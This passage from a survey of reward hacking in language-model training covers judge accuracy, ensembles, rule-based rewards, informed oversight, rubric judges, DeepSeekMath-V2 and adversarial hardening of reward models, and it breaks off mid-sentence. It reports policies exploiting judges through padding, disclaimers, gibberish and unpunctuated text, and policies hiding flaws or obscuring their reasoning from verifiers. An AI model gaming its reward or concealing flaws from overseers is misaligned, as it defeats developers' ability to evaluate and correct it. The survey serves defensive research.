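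*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for judges of writing. Reasoning judges were more accurate than non-reasoning judges on a fixed set of test answers, but they usually produced worse policies when used for training. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Larger judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

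The same paper found that a judge taken from partway through its training sometimes produced a better policy than the fully trained judge did, and that a judge's accuracy on familiar kinds of answer did not by itself predict how useful it would be. The judge in the table above illustrates why, with an accuracy of 99.9% on the answers the policy gives at the start but close to zero on those a long search selects.

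A judge that reasons does not guarantee protection against reward hacking. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a run in which a policy received perfect scores from such a judge while its accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

### Why no imperfect judge is safe for every policy

A better judge moves the peak further away, so a good enough one might seem to remove it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is a much stronger demand than it sounds. They call two reward functions "hackable" if some change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. In symbols, there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

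$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards. If we allow every possible policy, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only in trivial cases. Either they rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value and so teaches nothing.

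Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must choose a definite list of rooms, this proxy is safe, because no change to the list that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

If the robot can act at random, one policy might always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times out of ten, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Another might always clean only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Training that moves the robot from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9. The general proof uses the same idea. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy does each thing, and if two sets of weights rank policies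 differently, some small shift in those frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that every increase in an imperfect judge's score is harmless, even among policies that the judge already rates close to the best. But it does not show that training will find a harmful change, or how much harm such a change would do. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies improved for a long time before they declined. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy can be safe under limited optimisation.

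The result is compatible with Leike and colleagues' argument that a suitable reward function always exists. Their argument concerns only the best policies under that function, whereas Skalse and colleagues compare every pair of policies, including the mediocre ones that training passes through. The theorem also applies to each version of a judge that keeps learning. An update will not normally make the judge unhackable, but it can correct the errors the policy is close to exploiting.

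### Ensembles and the KL penalty

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how far combined judges share their mistakes, using reward models built on T5, a family of Google language models. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then trained each one five times on the same preference data. This produced 25 reward models per task and size, all with similar accuracy on ordinary test data.

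The models disagreed much more about the answers they ranked highest. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Averaging their scores should then cancel some of the errors, and it did. When the researchers used the largest models to select summaries of Reddit posts, a still larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the starting policy's in the following share of cases:

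| Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90% |

Taking the lowest of the five scores, the most cautious option, generally worked less well than taking the mean or the median.

In reinforcement learning, ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs led to overoptimisation least often, but they did not eliminate hacking. In a helpful-dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data, but about half of the policy's answers after it was trained against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and in a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes higher, so averaging could not remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles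 can capture uncertainty about borderline cases like those in their training data, but far from that data the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The amount of hacking detected also depended on the grader. A language model that was not trained on the preference data detected more than the large reward model, which was trained on the same data as the judges.

Running five judges takes about five times as much compute as running one, and pretraining each separately takes far more. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), researchers have since tried versions that need less compute, such as several scoring layers on one shared network or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. But judges that share more of the network may also share more of their errors.

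In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. A policy trained with the penalty ended at a shorter distance, but its gold score was no better than that of an unpenalised policy at the same distance. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. Stopping early is useful only if engineers know roughly where the gold score peaks, and outside an experiment they have no gold score to measure. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the penalty and ensembles complement each other, since a more robust judge gives a better result at any given distance.

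### DeepSeek-R1 and rule-based rewards

DeepSeek avoided learned judges for most of the training of its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using fixed rules to reward answers in mathematics, coding and logic. A program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests, and a smaller check covers the output's format. DeepSeek's researchers had observed that neural reward models were prone to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. They also objected that retraining a reward model takes substantial computing power and complicates the training process. This objection applies equally to updating the judge as a defence against reward hacking.

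DeepSeek could train for a long time with rule-based rewards. An early version of its model, called R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek had no rules for judging general requests, so it used reward models for them. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. To reduce bias, the researchers had a language model judge each pair four times with the order of the answers randomised, and they kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length. Even so, in one run they reported, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on competitive programming problems fell. In the final stage of training R1, they used these reward models for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

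A rule is still a proxy, as the points in CoastRunners were. Wang and colleagues point out that a program checking only the final answer also rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning. But comparing an answer with a known solution removes many of the exploits that a reward model allows, because it doesn't rely on a learned sense of quality that unusual wording can distort.

The choice is available only where a program can check for success. A program can check the solution to a maths problem with a known answer, but it can't check whether an essay is good. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which reliable rewards are hard to build. For such tasks, DeepSeek used examples annotated by people and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Its researchers hoped that a robust reward model would eventually allow longer training.

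## What does it mean for the judge to be stronger than the policy?

Amodei and colleagues wanted a reward agent more powerful than the policy, but they didn't specify in what way. A judge can have four kinds of advantage. It can be a more capable model. It can use more computing time on a verdict than the policy used on the answer. It can have information that the policy lacks, such as a reference answer or hidden tests. Or it can have the easier task, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

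### Capability, information and the difficulty of the task

A model that is good at a task is not automatically good at judging it. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on writing proofs of university-level mathematics and on marking 888 model-written proofs that human experts had already checked. Claude Opus 4.8 came second at writing undergraduate proofs, with a score of 59%, but recognised only 38% of the invalid proofs it was given to mark. GPT-5.5, which came first at writing with 65%, recognised 73%.

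On the 31 doctoral-level problems common to both tests, better provers rejected more invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But the correlation between writing proofs and overall accuracy as a judge was only 0.21, partly because some strong provers also rejected valid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the full test, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about notation or steps that mathematicians usually leave out.

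A judge larger than the policy can still be unreliable. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Scale AI, compared possible judges for a policy with 7 billion parameters, treating the majority verdict of three leading models as correct. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about four times as many parameters as the policy, yet it wrongly credited 37% of the medical criteria it checked, compared with 5% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

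Information can make up for a judge's lack of capability. In a test by Kong and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B recognised only 39% of the invalid proofs and accepted 95% of the valid ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a proof was sound. When they gave the same model an expert's analysis of each proof and asked it to grade other models' verdicts, its grades agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. Comparing a verdict with an expert's analysis is much easier than finding the flaw unaided.

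A rubric also gives the judge information that the policy lacks. Before training, Scale AI's policy scored about 0.25 out of 1 on medical questions, but it scored 0.75 when the researchers put the rubric into its prompt. That is about twice the best score it later reached when trained with the weaker of their two judges. A hidden rubric therefore gives the judge a large advantage, although training gradually teaches the policy which criteria rubrics tend to include.

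The simplest way to give the judge an advantage over the policy is to give it more computing time, because engineers can run the same judge on the same answer many times. But repetition helps only with flaws that the judge finds in at least some runs.

### When the policy knows more about its own answer

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments on learning from comparisons, analysed a case very favourable to the judge, in which the judge is smarter than the policy, makes good decisions and can take as long as it likes. He asked how such a judge should assign rewards so that the policy learns to make good decisions too, and called this the reward engineering problem.

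Even this judge can fail. Suppose the task is to draw an original picture, and the policy slightly alters an existing one. The policy needs only one picture to do this, but the judge might have to search every existing picture to detect the copying. The process that produced the picture contains evidence about its originality, but the judge is given only the result. The informed oversight problem is how to give the judge enough of that evidence.

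jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, states the condition that the judge has to meet. Its score must be an "efficient estimate" of the answer's true value relative to the policy. In other words, nothing the policy knows should allow it to predict whether the judge will score a given answer too high or too low. If $B(y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ and $U(y)$ is its true value, one way to write the condition is

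$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(y) - B(y) \;\big|\; \text{what the policy knows}\,\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every answer } y.$$

The judge can still be wrong about individual answers. But if the policy cannot predict the judge's errors, then given the policy's information, the answer with the highest expected score also has the highest expected value.

One of jessicat's counterexamples uses Sudoku. The policy has to submit a partly filled grid, which is valuable only if it has a correct completion. The puzzle has many solutions, so the judge can find some, but most will not match the policy's grid. A computer can complete an ordinary 9-by-9 grid almost instantly, so the example needs a puzzle too large for the judge to complete the policy's grid by search.

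Suppose the judge has learned from experience that 30% of plausible-looking grids can be completed, and scores every such grid 0.3. These scores are right on average, but the policy has information the judge lacks about how each grid was made. If the policy solved the whole puzzle before submitting part of it, the grid can be completed and should score 1. If it filled in numbers until nothing looked wrong, the grid probably can't be completed, and 0.3 is too high. Both grids receive the same reward, so training does not favour solving the puzzle. If guessing becomes more common and the judge learns that only 10% of grids can be completed, it will lower the score for solved and guessed grids alike. Updating the judge does not fix this unless it also learns something about the individual grid.

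The condition matters even if the policy has no plan to deceive anyone, because training can reinforce any feature that goes with overrating.

The Sudoku problem has an easy solution, because the policy can show its completed grid and the judge can check the rows, columns and boxes. jessicat gives an example where this does not work. A one-way function, such as SHA-256, is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the designers want a string that the function does not produce from any short input beginning with 111. An honest policy can pick a string at random, but it has no short proof that the string is acceptable. The judge would have to try every short input beginning with 111. If the part after 111 is 30 bits long, there are about a billion possibilities, which a computer can check. At 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$, which is too many to check even with extra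 computing time.

A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, which is a copy of the same entry, explains the difference. In the Sudoku example, the policy can prove that its answer is good, and a reward can encourage it to do so. In the other example, there may be a short proof that an answer is bad but no short proof that it is good. The practical problem is then getting the policy to reveal the arguments against its own answer. Software has the same asymmetry, since a programmer can show that a program works but usually can't briefly show that it contains no hidden backdoor.

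### Ways to inform the judge

The most direct solution is to show the judge how the policy reached its answer. If the judge has all the policy's information and can use it equally well, it can meet the condition. jessicat objects that the judge must then understand something about how the policy thinks. With language models, the judge can read the policy's written reasoning, but a policy trained against such a judge may learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing.

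Another idea, which Saunders discusses in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* and credits to Christiano, is to add a bonus for informative explanations to the judge's score. But an honest explanation can lower the judge's score by more than the bonus adds. Suppose a copied picture scores 0.9 if the copying goes unnoticed and 0.1 if it is exposed, an original scores 0.8, and a revealing explanation earns a bonus of 0.5. Copying and explaining earns 0.6, but copying and staying silent earns 0.9, so the policy does best by hiding the copying. The bonus can also encourage the policy to choose actions because they are easy to explain, even when they are not good.

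Saunders proposes a judge that scores each picture before reading the explanation, uses what it learns from the explanation on all later pictures, and gives the bonus only for new information. The first time the policy copies and explains, it gets 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. After that, the judge recognises the trick, so a copy gets 0.1 and an original at 0.8 becomes the best choice. Each picture is a separate episode, so the policy gains nothing from holding back an explanation to protect a later trick. This is a version of a judge that learns during training, except that the policy supplies the labels.

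Saunders also lists weaknesses of this method. The policy earns a high reward for each kind of explanation only once, so it has few chances to learn how to explain. It may be able to perform a trick long before it can explain it well, and nobody can detect the problem until then. The method fails if an explanation exposes one answer but does not help the judge recognise similar ones.

A different proposal by Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, uses the threat of a rare but heavy penalty. It assumes that engineers can specify a set of hints that always includes at least one capable of exposing concealment. If the judge catches a forbidden action only once in 1,000 attempts, a penalty of 1,000 makes the expected penalty 1 per attempt. The policy has to model this arrangement correctly, and engineers have to estimate the probability of detection. Ordinary trial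 and error may not be enough to teach the policy about the penalty, because 500 forbidden actions would bring no penalty about 61% of the time. GRPO would also remove most of the effect of a larger penalty, since it divides by the spread of the scores.

None of these proposals includes an experiment, and they concern a policy that knows more about its own answer than the judge does. Judges in current experiments often fail in a simpler way, by giving credit to answers that a more careful reader would reject.

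### A weak and a strong rubric judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Scale AI researchers measured how much a more accurate judge helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

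A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) assessed the policies. The panel, which had no part in the training, used the same rubrics as the training judges, so any difference in scores came from how the judges applied the criteria.

The main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and found the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected:

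$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects the criterion with weight 3 and one of those with weight 1. The exploitation rate is then 4/10, or 40%. A criterion does not count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure tends to underestimate exploitation.

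| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit the policy gained was wrong in the view of the whole panel. With the strong judge, the share was smaller and showed no upward trend. On answers marked by human experts, the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science on macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure, while the strong judge scored about 80 in both. This gap of only four to six points went with a large difference in exploitation. But a more accurate judge does not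 always reduce exploitation. In at least one other experiment, policies exploited the more accurate judge more often.

The exploitation rate is an imperfect measure. It can rise when real improvements become rarer, even if the number of exploits stays constant. An inconsistent judge can also credit a criterion at one check, drop it at the next and then credit it again, and the second credit counts as new. The strong judge may also have made fewer errors than the table suggests. It agreed with human experts about as well as the individual panel members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

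An outside test also showed training with the weak judge going wrong. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to grade the policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level. Even the weak judge's policy ended above its starting score, but HealthBench also uses rubrics, and comparisons without a rubric gave a less favourable result.

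Making the policy stronger did not make exploitation worse. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at each size, while the larger policies earned higher scores from the panel. Gao and colleagues also found little effect of policy size, so the judge's accuracy may matter more than its size relative to the policy, at least with models like these. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so all these comparisons are somewhat uncertain.

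The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake as the weak one, only about a seventh as often. An automatic classification of 53,447 wrong credits sorted them into three groups of similar size:

- **Partial answers to compound criteria (36%).** The criterion asks for two things and the judge accepts one.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge treats something that the answer only implies as if it were there.
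- **Loose matching (29%).** The judge accepts the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

These proportions barely changed during training or between subjects. Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one therefore reduced the number of openings for reward hacking but did not eliminate any kind of opening.

The paper also introduces a warning sign that does not need a stronger judge, called the self-internalisation gap. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the gap is the difference between the average log-probability per token it gives those answers with the rubric and without it. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to produce such answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's own score kept rising. An engineer could use this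 to decide when to stop training, provided the rubric contains the right criteria.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Scale AI's researchers had a panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without a rubric.

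Their ratings on a scale of 1 to 7 help to explain the reversal:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers covered more but were less accurate and longer, with average length rising from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The rubrics encouraged such answers, because 90.2% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a safety warning or a style of presentation, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy's share of the available credit for including things rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the credit for avoiding things fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers,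 from 25.6% to 60.4%.

Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. A longer answer satisfies more of the rubric's items, but each extra claim is another chance for an error that the rubric may not penalise. A more capable judge cannot correct this if it is told to check only those items.

The evidence for this explanation is a correlation. A direct test would require training policies with rebalanced rubrics, which Scale AI's team left for later work. The comparison without rubrics was not neutral either, because the models were told to count false claims, rate conciseness, and score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. These are reasonable standards for medical advice, but different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the starting model.

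Greater accuracy reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even in the best of the four runs, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when the grader had no rubric.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Mathematical proof suits a judge better, because a proof is either valid or not, and an expert can usually find the flaw in an invalid one. DeepSeek's earlier rule-based rewards checked only final answers, so they could not be used for problems that ask for a proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge proofs without a reference solution, then used it to train another model to write proofs.

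They had a language model write proofs for 17,503 competition problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound reasoning with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The judge, which they call the verifier, was trained by reinforcement learning to list a proof's flaws and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so it received 0.5 for giving a 1 to a proof worth 0.5.

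Under this reward, the verifier could give a flawed proof the correct score, invent the flaw, and still earn full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, using examples of the verifier's criticism marked by mathematicians, to check whether the problems the verifier lists are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so a correct score with invented reasons no longer earned full reward. The average mark for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also measured this improvement, so part of the gain could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

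The policy, or proof generator, has to write a proof and then assess it in the same way as the verifier. If both parts are in the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the policy gives itself, and $m$ is the mark for the quality of its self-assessment. The table gives the highest possible reward in several cases, with $m = 1$.

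| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy that has failed to find a proof gets more reward for admitting it than for claiming success. It gets still more for fixing the flaw in its attempt before it finishes, which is the behaviour Shao and colleagues wanted to encourage.

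But the formula measures honesty by agreement with the verifier. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw that the verifier misses. A policy that claims the proof is perfect can earn 1, while one that correctly points out the flaw and scores itself 0 gets 0.76. Unless the verifier finds the flaw, the reward discourages the policy from revealing it, which is a small example of the informed oversight problem.

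As the policy improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and human experts need more time to label them. Shao and colleagues dealt with this by spending more computing time on the labels than on an ordinary verdict:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, independently.
2. When an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks the report several times, and a majority must confirm it.
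3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis finds a real problem, the proof is labelled correct. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.
5. The verifier trains on the new labels and becomes better at finding such flaws in a single attempt.

If the verifier has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw in one attempt, it has about a 99.9% chance of detecting it at least once in 64 independent attempts. The meta-verifier then only needs to confirm the criticism, which is easier than discovering the flaw. Extra computing time spent on labelling can therefore make the next version of the judge more capable. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

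If the verifier cannot detect a flaw, it will miss it in all 64 attempts, and more attempts would not help. The procedure then labels the flawed proof correct and trains the next verifier to accept it. The risk may be greater because the policy started each round as a copy of the verifier, and the next verifier started from a model that combined the abilities of both. The verifier was therefore stronger than the policy mainly because it had an easier task and more computing time, not because it was a more capable model.

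The final model did well when mathematicians, rather than the verifier, marked its proofs. For each competition problem, it wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 analyses, and on the others it usually identified real flaws in its own work.

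These results are good evidence that a learned judge can support training on a difficult task. They don't show how much repeatedly updating the verifier contributed, because the experiments include no comparison with a fixed verifier. Proof is also unusually well suited to a learned judge, because experts largely agree on what counts as an error and everything needed to find one is on the page.

### Accepting a proof only when every check agrees

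Kong and colleagues used repeated checks more strictly. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to grade proofs, using about 2,000 expert annotations, with about 1,200 repaired proofs added as examples of valid work. They ran this judge eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. The reasoning is that most runs may miss a subtle flaw, so a single objection deserves more weight than several approvals.

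On 94 proofs not seen in training, the rule raised the share of invalid proofs the judge rejected from 77% to 85%, but lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. GPT-5.5 rejected 80% of the invalid proofs but accepted only 63% of the valid ones, so the judge, a much smaller model with specialised training, was better overall.

The gain is much smaller than if the eight runs made independent mistakes. A single run accepted 23% of invalid proofs, so eight independent runs would all accept an invalid proof less than once in 100,000 times, but the actual figure was 15%. Independent runs would also have passed only about 19% of valid proofs through all eight checks. The runs evidently agreed on most proofs, including many that they got wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same limit with ensembles, and eight runs of one model have even more in common than separately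 trained models do.

The rule's protection also depends on how often the policy succeeds. If only one in ten of its proofs is valid, then at these error rates about 28% of the proofs that pass a single check would be valid, compared with 37% of those that pass all eight, so most rewarded proofs would still be wrong. Kong and colleagues chose proofs that were hard to judge, so the figures should be better for ordinary proofs. But they used the rule to grade a benchmark, not to train a policy, and training would favour whatever errors all eight runs miss.

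## How is a judge hardened by training it against an attacker?

A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but training still pushes the policy towards the ones that remain. In adversarial training, engineers try to find those mistakes first by training a separate model, the attacker, to write outputs that the judge overrates. They decide which of the attacker's high-scoring outputs are exploits, then use these to correct the reward.

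The idea goes back to the reward agent that Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016. In their version, and in one Leike and colleagues proposed two years later, a person would review whatever the search found. An early experiment with language models, the prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues (2024), trained a judge against an adversary. As *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* points out, that method works only on tasks such as school mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The methods of 2025 and 2026 also aim at tasks where no program can do this. They mostly replace the human reviewer with other models, which makes them affordable but allows those models' errors to affect the correction.

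### Three ways to correct the reward

Suppose a judge scores a good answer 0.8 and an exploit 0.9. Engineers can retrain the judge on the pair, with the good answer labelled as better, after which it might score similar exploits 0.3. The retraining can also lower the scores of good answers that resemble the exploit.

Alternatively, engineers can leave the judge unchanged and scale its scores down. A second model estimates the probability that each answer is genuine, and the reward is the judge's score multiplied by that estimate. With estimates of 0.95 for the good answer and 0.2 for the exploit, the rewards become 0.76 and 0.18. This method makes sense only if the scores are never negative, and a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If the judge had given the exploit −1, multiplying by 0.2 would raise its reward to −0.2.

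Engineers can also subtract a penalty for the part of the score that comes from hacking. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this method in *IR³* to repair policies that had already learned to hack. They needed no separate attacker because the exploits came from the hacked policy.

They first reconstructed what the policy had learned to pursue. They gave a new reward model sets of five answers to the same prompt, one from the policy after reinforcement learning and four from the policy before it, and trained the model to pick out the one from after. The model therefore gave high scores to the kinds of answers that reinforcement learning had made more common. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to express each score as a sum of contributions from those features. They classed a feature as a hacking feature if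 it raised the scores of known hacked answers and its contribution to those scores was at least two standard deviations higher than usual. For a policy that had learned to write overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating points, adding unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

The corrected reward is

$$R_{\text{clean}} - \eta\, R_{\text{hack}},$$

where $R_{\text{hack}}$ is the total contribution of the hacking features, $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the rest of the score, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a padded answer gets 2.0 from clean features and 1.5 from hacking features, while a plain answer gets 2.2 and 0.1. The original total favours the padded answer by 3.5 to 2.3. Ignoring the hacking features favours the plain one by 2.2 to 2.0, and subtracting them with $\eta = 1$ widens its lead to 2.1 against 0.5.

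In one test, ignoring the hacking features reduced the gap between proxy reward and gold score from 1.86 to 0.62, and subtracting them reduced it to 0.41. In another, subtraction cut a policy's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the policy still refused harmful ones. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so engineers must already know what the hack looks like. They can also apply the method only after a training run has gone wrong.

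### Adv-RM

Adv-RM, the method of *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, retrains the judge. It uses disagreement between two reward models to mark suspect answers. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T, \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the judge under attack and $R_2$ is the score from the second reward model. The threshold $T$ is the average score that the first judge gives to the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The attacker therefore has to please the first judge and displease the second.

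The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. When they gave the two judges equal weight instead, the attacker's success rate fell from 93% to 16%. Suppose one answer scores 4 with the first judge and 0.5 with the second, on a scale where the average is 0, and another answer scores 1 and −2. With $\lambda = 1$, the attacker earns more for the first answer (3.5) than for the second (3), even though both judges rate the first above average and disagree only about how good it is. With $\lambda = 10$, the first answer earns −1 and the second earns 21.

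In the Atari experiments, Christiano, Ibarz and their colleagues tried using disagreement to choose clips for labelling, but it was a poor guide. Adv-RM's preliminary tests suggest this is because disagreement is a useful sign of a bad answer only when it is extreme. Among ordinary answers from the starting model, disagreement between the two reward models had a correlation of only −0.05 with the gold score. Among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70.

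The method turns the attacks into training data without any human labels:

1. Keep the attacker's answers that score above the threshold and cause unusually strong disagreement, at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.
2. Pair each one with an above-average answer from the starting model, and mark the ordinary answer as preferred.
3. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.
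4. Train a new attacker against the new judge and repeat.

After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse. The researchers attributed this to the judge overfitting to the attacks, which were too similar.

They also attacked three leading reward models. An attack counted as successful if the judge preferred the attacker's answer but a separate grader preferred the ordinary one. The table gives the success rate according to each grader.

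| Judge under attack | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The attacker started from a model with 8 billion parameters, yet it easily fooled even a judge more than 40 times as large. Its exploits were crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to answers without punctuation. Attacks that worked on one judge rarely worked on another.

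The researchers then trained policies against hardened 8-billion-parameter judges. These policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary judge. However, in the experiment with a gold reward model, the best of these policies was only slightly better than the best conventionally trained one. The main benefit of Adv-RM is therefore a wider margin for error in deciding when to stop training. Engineers who knew exactly when to stop would gain little from it, but outside an experiment they usually don't know.

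The full procedure, with two rounds of attack, took three times as much computing as training an ordinary judge and policy (672 hours on A100 chips, up from 224), because each round needs a newly trained attacker and another judge.

Adv-RM also misses errors that the two reward models share. With $\lambda = 10$, an exploit that both models score 3 gives the attacker a reward of 3 − 30 = −27. Training therefore discourages the attacker from exploiting shared errors, and the judge gets no examples of them. In the experiments with a gold reward model, the two reward models had the same training data and differed only in random seed, so they probably shared many errors, as the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues did.

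### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Another approach is to look for evidence of hacking inside the judge. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) froze the reward model and trained a second network, the auditor, to detect hacking from the reward model's internal activations. These are the thousands of numbers that represent an answer before the model reduces them to one score. Two answers can get the same score for very different reasons, and the activations may still contain the difference.

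The auditor is small, with 25 to 50 million parameters. It takes 4,096 numbers from the reward model's last layer before the score and outputs $A$, its estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. The attacker, which the paper calls the Hacker, starts as a copy of the ordinary policy and learns to maximise

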